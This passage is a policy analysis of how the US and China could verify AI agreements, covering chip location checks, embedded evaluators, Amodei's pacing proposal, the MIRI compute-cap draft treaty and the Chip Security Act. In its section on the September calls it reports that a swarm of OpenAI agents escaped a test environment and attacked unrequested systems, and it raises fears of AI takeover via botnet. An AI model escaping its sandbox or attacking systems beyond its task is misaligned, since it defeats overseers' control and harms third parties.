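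Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The more China relies on its own processors, the less a feature required by Washington can reveal about Chinese AI, and the more an agreement would depend on China adding a similar feature to its own chips. The United States can't require that through export rules, because it doesn't sell China those chips. Beijing would have to agree to it, presumably in exchange for equivalent checks on American chips. Beijing would also have little reason to accept Nvidia's existing tools, which the company now uses against smuggling.

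### What the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange safety practices, without bargaining over their safety measures or discussing export controls. The failure in Geneva in 2024 is a good reason for this approach. If safety cooperation becomes a concession, each new chip rule gives Beijing an excuse to withhold it. The approach also suits measures that a government would take for its own protection, such as testing models for their ability to help hackers.

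As with the Lima statement, though, neither side adopts its measures in exchange for the other's, so the measures create no demand for verification hardware. The only chip features likely to spread under this approach are those that companies or export officials want anyway.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, wants the talks to produce some constraints on both sides. Constraints would give each government a reason to cheat and therefore a reason to check on the other. The hardware needed for those checks depends on what the governments restrict. A limit on the size of training runs would require records from the chips and a search for undeclared data centers. Violations of a ban on certain uses of AI in cyberattacks would leave evidence mainly in networks, so inspectors might never examine a chip.

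Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology policy, sees the purpose of the talks as crisis management. Of the four views, his is the closest to what the governments have set up, and it mostly calls for contact lists, secure lines and rehearsals. It would affect hardware only indirectly. A serious incident might persuade both governments that an apology by phone was not enough, and they might then want proof of what a model had done. A new chip feature takes years to reach most data centers, so hardware work that waited for an incident would start late.

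Salvador of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, makes the most direct case for hardware. Salvador wants agreements backed by "technical means of verification". The phrase recalls the "national technical means" of Cold War arms control, chiefly satellites, which each side used to watch the other from outside its territory. Salvador's wording could therefore cover satellite images and power data as well as chips, and a government that distrusted its rival might prefer methods that need no cooperation. But satellite images can't show what a chip is computing, so an agreement on how AI is trained or used would need verification methods that work closer to the chip.

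Salvador's position shows that verification has support near the administration. It isn't an official request, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's reluctance to accept any guardrails. The administration would have to want an agreement worth verifying before it asked for ways to verify one.

MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire and Salvador largely about whether unverified cooperation leads to a firmer agreement. If officials who exchange testing methods come to use the same definitions and tests, they will have laid some of the groundwork for a later agreement. They may also get used to talks in which neither side has to give anything up, and put off the harder questions.

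Diplomats can discuss AI safety and export controls separately, but the same location report from a chip can be used both to verify a safety agreement and to enforce export controls. If Washington wanted Beijing to accept such a chip, it would have to promise not to use reports collected for a treaty to enforce export controls, and let China check that it kept that promise.

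## Proposals for a joint US–Chinese slowdown of frontier AI

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable models. The most complete proposal came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with China, to the extent that they can verify it. Unlike what the Trump–Xi summits produced on AI, a slowdown would require both countries to give up something they want, so each would have a reason to check on the other. But so far the companies have turned to human evaluators, and the chip feature that Amodei supports is meant to enforce export controls.

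### The September calls and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. AI models already generate 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

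Employees had also been pressing for change. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins with the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace the automation of AI research, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion between two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

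Amodei's essay came out on Saturday, September 12. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would have to build many of the chips for any verification scheme, had dissented two days earlier. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead (The Patriot Post, 2026, *AI*).

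Neither government welcomed the idea. Trump, already reluctant to add guardrails, replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes China's response partly to Beijing's opposition to American containment, and thinks its position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the Washington summit, also advised against ruling out a slowdown by the two leaders, because fears of catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of their agenda.

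### Three steps and four possible agreements

By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
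2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei argues that any international agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a secret violation could tilt the balance of power. According to Parekh, Amodei considers four possible agreements with Beijing and thinks some are much more likely than others.

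| Possible agreement | Amodei's assessment | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI for bioweapons | Feasible | No state or private laboratory is using AI this way |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to give teeth | The released model is the one that passed the tests |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | On the edge of possible | How much each company's models contribute to building the next ones |
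| Full pause | Unlikely any time soon | Nobody is training a frontier model, openly or in secret |

Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the US–Soviet arms talks that led to limits on missile launchers in the 1970s. A similar agreement on AI would need much more intrusive inspection than SALT did. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show how much of a company's research its own models are doing.

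The Patriot Post raises another objection to Cold War comparisons: a warhead has one purpose, while the same AI system can serve civilian and military ones. But dual use alone does not prevent monitoring. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors have long monitored them because they can measure how far the uranium has been enriched. AI, however, has no equally good measure of when a civilian system becomes dangerous.

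In a second essay on November 30, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)). A week later, Betz (2026) reported that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two positions are compatible if he does not expect anyone to meet the condition soon. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026), from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, applies the condition to any slowdown. That is harder to reconcile with the second essay, where Anthropic promised to slow down slightly on its own.

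### How much time an American lead can buy

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If the lead is *L* months and American developers drop to a fraction *s* of their speed while Chinese developers maintain theirs, the lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month and runs out after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would last a year at half speed, or five years at 90 percent of full speed. In both cases, the Americans would have delayed their progress by a total of six months.

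Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for making AI safe. If the lead over China is shorter than that, the remaining time has to come from slowing China, either by restricting its access to technology or by persuading it to slow down. Amodei wants to do both. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling, the remote use of chips abroad, and the theft of models. According to Parekh, he thinks the window for this is three to five years. Anthropic has also urged tighter controls in a paper on the state of US–China competition in 2028.

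The second essay restates the plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It backs three bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The act would require location checks, and one of its sponsors told a U.S. Congress committee in June 2025 that it would also make companies alert the government when they detect diversion. The proposal therefore supports a hardware mandate as well as an agreement with China, but the mandate is meant to catch smugglers rather than to verify the agreement.

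Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends that the government speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other, while extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power. This makes some sense, because a country about to lose its lead is unlikely to agree to slow down. But the larger the lead, the more a slowdown looks to Beijing like a way of preserving it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) adds that an overwhelming lead could make China think it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

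### Measuring a slowdown

The industry has to agree on what pacing means before anyone can verify that a company is doing it. Leicht lists several possible measures: thresholds for what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, and how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. Chips could supply evidence about the last two, but little about what a model can do.

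Amodei prefers capability "checkpoints". For example, a model that could break out of common sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software) would need certified safety properties before release. He considers limits on inputs such as training compute easier to game. This concern is reasonable, because a company that has reached a compute limit can look for better algorithms or move work to a stage of development that the limit does not cover. It is also discouraging for verification hardware, because chips are best at measuring quantities like compute, which he trusts least as a basis for limits.

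Compliance with a pledge to slow progress is harder to verify than compliance with a limit on compute, because inspectors would have to estimate how fast a laboratory would have gone without the pledge. From outside, a laboratory that is honoring an agreement looks much like one that is stuck on a technical problem. A dishonest laboratory could also show inspectors last year's model and keep the new one for internal use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that instead restricts the scale of training, which inspectors could measure.

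Anthropic's own pledges show how much the wording matters. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei proposes legislation with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

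Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait absurdly short and likens it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that six more generations of models will come between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

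Chips would be of little use for checking the 14-day wait. A signed fingerprint could show that the new model was running on a particular server, but the pledge allows the model to run for some purposes, such as safety research. Someone would have to read the code, and probably question the researchers, to judge whether an experiment was meant to make the next model safer or more capable. This would be difficult because many experiments do both.

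The delay in pretraining until January would be much easier to verify with the help of chips than slower progress would. Pretraining occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it leaves traces in power use and chip activity. Inspectors would still need to distinguish it from other large jobs, and a rival government would worry about data centers that the company had not declared.

### Inspectors before chips

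Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment. These are people from organizations such as the nonprofit METR who have desks, badges and laptops at the AI company. Leicht says they have access to the company's internal models, logs, processes and communications. Anthropic has committed to letting them publish their findings without its editorial control, except for redactions for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality reasons. The evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered.

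In a CBS interview, Amodei compared the evaluators to food inspectors and said that they might one day come from government. When the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with the technology, he replied that they could tell companies how fast a pace they could handle, which might help set the speed limit (Long Yue (龙玥), in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*).

Evaluators are also available now, while new chip features are years away. The Patriot Post reported that OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic in offering outside evaluators access. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord on AI had advocated similar steps across the industry. By contrast, no company or government is known to have ordered chips to verify a slowdown. Nvidia announced its location requirement for foreign neoclouds on the day of Amodei's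 second essay, but its stated purpose was US export audits.

A company can still ignore its evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also doubts that AI companies can police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A Chinese columnist makes a similar objection in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, comparing frontier AI to a martial arts manual that everyone in a novel is fighting over. The hero who locks the manual away has no interest in selling it, and the rival schools accept him as an arbiter. The columnist argues that neither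 is true of Amodei.

Between governments, the problem is the access evaluators would have. An American evaluator working inside a Chinese laboratory would see its training methods and perhaps its plans, and a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would see what Amodei wants to protect from theft. Neither government has offered such access, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to it soon.

Inspectors have worked at sensitive sites before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah. But they monitored what left through the gates and did not monitor the design work. An AI slowdown would restrict the design work itself, and a finished model can be sent out over a network.

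Governments could instead have their own evaluators assess domestic laboratories and then exchange reports, or they could invite evaluators from a third country. Domestic evaluators would know the laboratories best, but a rival would have little reason to believe them, especially if their government was complicit in cheating. Third-country evaluators would be more credible, though both sides would suspect them of passing on secrets.

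These difficulties could eventually increase demand for verification hardware, because a device that reports only whether a cluster is pretraining a model reveals much less than a person who can read internal messages. Most likely, companies will accept evaluators first, governments will then refuse to admit each other's evaluators, and negotiators will look for narrower technical checks instead. Someone would have to develop those checks in advance. Singer considers verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but says the science is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible or which tools would be most useful.

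### Throttling as a bargaining chip

Even good verification would not give China a reason to sign. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib assume that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington therefore needs leverage as well as an appeal to shared danger. In their view, it should be prepared to threaten "throttling", most naturally by restricting the trade that China's AI industry depends on, and use the threat to secure a deal under which both countries slow down.

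An equal slowdown would lengthen the American lead in calendar time. If China is six months behind and both countries drop to half speed, China will need a year to reach the point where the United States is today, which doubles the lead. A shared ceiling on capabilities would be more attractive to Beijing, because China could keep going until it reached the same level as the United States. Washington would like a ceiling much less, so the two governments could also bargain over whether to limit speed or capabilities.

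The threat of trade restrictions may fail if Washington plans to keep them even after China agrees to a slowdown. Suppose Beijing values an unrestricted race at 10, a mutual slowdown at 6, and a race under heavy trade restrictions at 4. Without a threat, it races. If it believes the threat, it takes the deal, because 6 is better than 4. But if keeping the restrictions would reduce the value of the deal to 3, Beijing does better by racing under restrictions.

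This puts Goldstein and Salib at odds with Amodei. Their bargain requires restrictions that Washington is willing to lift or not impose, while he wants to keep export controls in place during negotiations. The two approaches could coexist if existing controls stayed and only new ones were negotiable. But Washington already withholds its best chips, and China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, so threatening further chip controls may have little effect. China can also retaliate, for instance by restricting rare earths, and it has less to fear from losing American chips as it relies more on its own.

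A mutual deal would need a way to verify that the known laboratories in both countries were keeping to the agreed pace and that neither government was running a secret project. China would also want assurance that the United States was not holding it back by other means, such as blocking shipments, but that would be easy to check because buyers would notice if goods failed to arrive. Compliance with the slowdown itself is much harder to observe. If American officials suspected China of cheating, they would have to decide whether to restrict trade on weak evidence, and a mistake could end the agreement. The threat of restrictions would, however, provide the penalty that Karpf says Amodei's evaluators lack, at least for Chinese violations. It is less clear how China would respond to an American violation.

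Such a deal would also give Beijing a specific reason to distrust American verification chips. A location report that confirmed China's compliance would show Washington which data centers to cut off if the deal broke down. A chip with an expiring license, like the RAND design, could throttle itself. Beijing would presumably insist on devices that can report what a chip is doing but cannot slow it down, and would want to take some apart to check.

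## A draft treaty that caps computing power

The most detailed proposal for capping the computing power used to train AI is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. No government is known to have adopted the draft or ordered equipment because of it. Going by the draft's numbers, verification chips could show what known data centers had done, but they would do little to expose small hidden sites, which could break the cap within a year.

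### What the draft requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each council member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

| Training compute, in operations | Rule |
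|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval, monitoring, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

The cap is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took three times the limit, according to Scher and colleagues, who counted 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. They wanted a margin because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

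American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve a run in the middle band in writing before it began. The developer would have to show the technical body its code and data.

Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Governments would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and let inspectors monitor chip factories.

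Declared facilities would be under continuous inspection. The draft lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, and reruns of declared work. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Each year, the council could order up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites in any one country, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

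The voting rule undermines that last power. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. A country that blocked an inspection under the MIRI draft would look guilty, but its rival would still not know what was in the building.

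Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could also leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to track chips and researchers. As a last resort, the draft would allow countries to sabotage or bomb facilities that were working toward superintelligence. A country that withdrew would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Whether someone would accept all this depends partly on how likely they think extinction is, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

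### Measuring a training run

An inspector can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The model-based estimate counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or just over 10^24 operations.

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the time they ran. An H100 can peak at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but in practice training might use 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A thousand of them would therefore take

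10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At the draft's price per chip, the hardware needed to break the cap in a month would cost about $31 million, which many companies and some universities could afford.

Scher and colleagues calculate that the same thousand chips would need only 11.7 days to reach the cap if they ran at half their peak speed and used 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. An inspector who knew only that the chips had been training for 29 days could not tell whether they had performed 10^24 operations or 2.5 × 10^24. If inefficient software used only 30 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the total would be 7.5 × 10^23, below the cap.

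The chips' location would reveal even less, because it would be the same whether they had trained a banned model or stood idle.

The two estimates are more useful together. Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^23 operations on these chips, which should take about two weeks. If power meters show the chips under full load for four weeks, the developer has to explain the other two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The explanation may be innocent, since developers often calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, which can add about a third to the hardware's operation count. A treaty would have to specify whether these repeats counted toward the cap.

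Inspectors would also want evidence that the declared run took place. They could rerun random parts of it on computers they trust and compare the results. If the developer's log has 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one false segment. Rerunning that sample for a run at the cap would take 3 × 10^22 operations, or about nine days on 100 chips. The calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the comparison. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge results that pass, and they list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

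A developer could also try to split one illegal run into two smaller ones. Two runs of 6 × 10^23 operations are each below the main cap, but if the second continues training the model from the first, it exceeds the lower cap on further training. To catch this, an inspector must know which model each run started from. A chip could record this by signing a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters at the start and end of every run.

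### What inspectors would need to establish

The draft gives inspectors four claims to check, and chips are useful for some more than others.

| Claim | On-chip evidence | Off-chip evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register lists every chip | Signed identity of each chip that responds | Factory, memory and sales records | Gaps in the records of older and smuggled chips |
| The chips are where the register puts them | Timed replies to known servers | Cameras, seals, site visits | Removal of chips between checks |
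| No training run exceeded the cap | Signed records of code, data and models | Power and network data, reruns, interviews | Security flaws in chips; wide error margins outside them |
| No hidden sites exist | Almost none, unless chips need a license to run | Satellites, power records, intelligence, whistleblowers | Resemblance of small sites to ordinary buildings |

Counting chips mostly involves paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible for new chips because few companies can make the essential parts. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's growing chip industry complicates the count.

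Older chips are harder to account for, and attestation cannot detect chips that were never registered. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

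Inspectors can check where declared chips are without new hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors read chip identifiers and activity logs on site, and cites the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of data center entrances as highly feasible in under two years, because ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them. Checking locations by radio or network signal could reduce the number of visits.

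On-chip features are most useful for checking the third claim, the size of training runs. According to Baker and colleagues, these features give the most direct view of what a chip has computed, and a signed certificate could tie a finished model to particular code and data. The certificates are complete only if the owner cannot delete them or run the chip without producing them. To ensure this, the chip needs a secure implementation of secure boot, a feature that lets it start only with approved system software.

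Current chips are probably not secure enough to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. They add that Nvidia's leading chips lack a region used only for security, and that manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

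Off-chip devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a sensor records the chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Operators could fit some of these devices to existing servers. Both governments could examine a simple device more thoroughly than an AI chip and have it made by a supplier they both trust.

The drawback is imprecision, because an inspector has to infer a computation from outside. Power readings may have a margin of error large enough to hide a small job. Baker and colleagues think narrowing that margin could require a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per server rack would cost less but miss more. To see all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign networking hardware, which is sometimes in the same package as the chip.

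The "guarantee processor" has features of both approaches. It would be in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip, but Baker and colleagues class it as off-chip because a separate processor does the checking. Because it is separate, engineers can design it for security alone. The strongest versions would still need new hardware around the AI chip, so they would have a long lead time, as on-chip features do.

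None of the main surveys relies on chips alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 survey led by Ben Harack at Oxford proposes combining on-chip and off-chip mechanisms with inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections. Baker's survey and *Mechanisms to Verify* do the same.

The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities such as military data centers, but governments would be most suspicious of foreign equipment at these sites.

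Baker and colleagues believe states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but they are considering thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft's cap. Their conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the smallest violations the draft is meant to prevent.

### Small hidden sites

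The size of the hidden site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that ban training above a set number of operations: 10^24 in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The table assumes the same useful speed as before, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, and uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of data centers of different sizes.

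| Cap, in operations | H100s that would reach it in a year | Approximate power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.08 megawatts | Could fit in a shipping container |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.8 megawatts | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 80 megawatts | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites |

Only the last of these is above 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites become reliable at detecting data centers. That figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis did not involve anyone trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

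A cautious cap is therefore hard to verify, and raising it enough to make verification easy would allow much larger models. A developer could make detection harder still by splitting a thousand chips among 63 sites of 16 chips each. The draft forbids this if the sites work together, and it bans research into training methods that would make it practical. But an inspector who found one such site would see only a small, legal group of chips. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers to detect sites that are working together.

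Expiring licenses, as in the RAND design, are one chip feature that could help with hidden sites, because a secret cluster would become useless without regular renewals. But whoever issued the licenses could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which each country licenses its own chips through a small set of machines that the other country monitors. The other country could see that a license had been issued but could not withhold it. This might satisfy Beijing, but it would work only on chips built with the feature, and only as long as nobody had broken it.

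The MIRI draft also mentions mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Because the council acts by consensus, China and the United States could each veto an order to disable their own chips. Neither country would need to fear a foreign kill switch, but the switch would lose most of its value for enforcing the treaty between them.

### How long older chips would matter

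If every new AI chip carried a verification feature from a certain date, and the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, older chips would provide 40 percent of the total after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. The total stock of computing power grows at the same rate only if sales have been rising steadily for some time. The calculation also assumes that the feature works and that no older chips go out of use. Retiring older chips would make their share fall faster.

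The assumption that Chinese manufacturers take part matters more. If companies that supply 6 percent of new capacity (close to Huawei's share of AI chips in 2025) leave the feature out, chips without it will make up 12 percent of total capacity after three years instead of 6 percent. Most of that extra capacity will probably be in China, where American inspectors would need the feature most.

A treaty could also slow the replacement of older chips, and with it the spread of new features. A ban on large training runs would remove a major reason to buy new chips, and the draft would let the council limit production, so a treaty like this one would probably end the boom in chip purchases. If growth in computing capacity fell to 1.5-fold a year, older chips would still make up 30 percent of the total after three years.

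For a fixed cap on training, however, the falling share of older chips is misleading. After three years, the total stock of computing power will be almost 16 times as large, and the chips that existed at the start will provide 6 percent of it. But unless their owners retire them, the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count will still work, and a thousand of them can reach the draft's cap in a month. Scher and colleagues make this argument against plans that would monitor only new chips. The falling share would be more reassuring under an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs, if those runs kept growing beyond what older chips could handle.

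### Whether to build before a treaty exists

The argument for building early rests on these delays. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take another two or three years for older chips to fall to a small share of capacity, for a total of four to eight years. They think retrofitting could shorten the second stage to one or two years, but only if governments already knew where the chips were.

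If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year during that time, it will be 9 times smaller after two years and 243 times smaller after five. A system designed to monitor clusters of thousands of chips might arrive when a few dozen were enough for the same capability. This is a good reason to start soon, though the hardware could still be obsolete by the time it is finished.

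Having verification equipment ready would also make an agreement less expensive, because the draft requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks would increase political support by letting permitted work continue. Without them, governments in a crisis might have to choose between shutting down valuable data centers and trusting each other.

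One objection is that nobody knows what a treaty would require. Negotiators might limit training, how companies run models, or which experiments they perform. A device that counts training operations would not reveal whether an existing model was carrying out cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that checking many different rules would require knowing which models, data and code a chip has used. A secure record of those could therefore serve several possible treaties. But negotiators would still have to settle who holds the keys, how much the record reveals and how small a job it must capture. Engineers can change some of this later through software, but not the parts fixed in silicon.

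The objection that off-chip checks could come sooner is harder to answer. Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers without any new hardware, and they could monitor entrances within two years. The draft begins with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. Its first version therefore creates more demand for trained people, cameras and meters than for verification chips.

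But the quick methods have limits. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation. As AI takes over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential informants. The more precise off-chip methods need preparation, because someone has to design and manufacture the sensors and build computing clusters that both countries trust to analyze the data. Having off-chip checks available is a reason for governments to change what they build first, but not a good reason to wait for a treaty.

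A third objection is that an unused feature costs money and creates a security risk. The money may be the smaller problem. If the feature added, for illustration, $50 to each of 4 million chips, it would cost $200 million. Replacing the same number of chips later would cost 600 times as much, on Baker's figures. This comparison overstates the savings from building the feature early, because governments would surely try external sensors before replacing every chip. It also omits the harm an attacker could do. A dormant reporting feature could leak commercial secrets, and someone who stole the keys to a dormant off switch could shut down data centers in a country that had never signed a treaty.

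These objections are stronger against putting a finished feature in every chip than against building prototypes. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot programs and red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the equipment. A prototype that fails such a test costs little, and engineers learn what to fix before they build the feature into millions of chips. External sensors are good candidates for early trials because operators could remove or replace them if a treaty required something else.

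Scher and colleagues also put research first. The steps they recommend for today include work on tamper-resistant chips and a US interagency group to plan for location verification and more advanced features. In their proposed sequence, the United States and China would not test methods for checking chip use until they were already negotiating limits. By then, American engineers might have spent years designing equipment without China's involvement, and Beijing would have little reason to trust it.

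## The US effort to make exported chips report their location

American lawmakers and officials are already pushing for chips that report their location, so that they can catch smugglers. China has no part in the work. No sponsor of the main bill, the Chip Security Act, is known to have cited talks with China as a reason for it, and Congress had not made a final decision on the bill by the end of November 2026. The basic method is to time a signal to the chip and back. This could also help show that chips are near the sites a country has declared under a treaty, but most of the arrangements around the method would have to change first.

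### From a bill to a company requirement

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, in response to reports that smugglers were still getting controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) directs the Commerce Department to issue standards for security mechanisms in chips. Exporters would have 180 days to add location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version. They would also have to tell the department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip, or if it turned up outside its licensed location.

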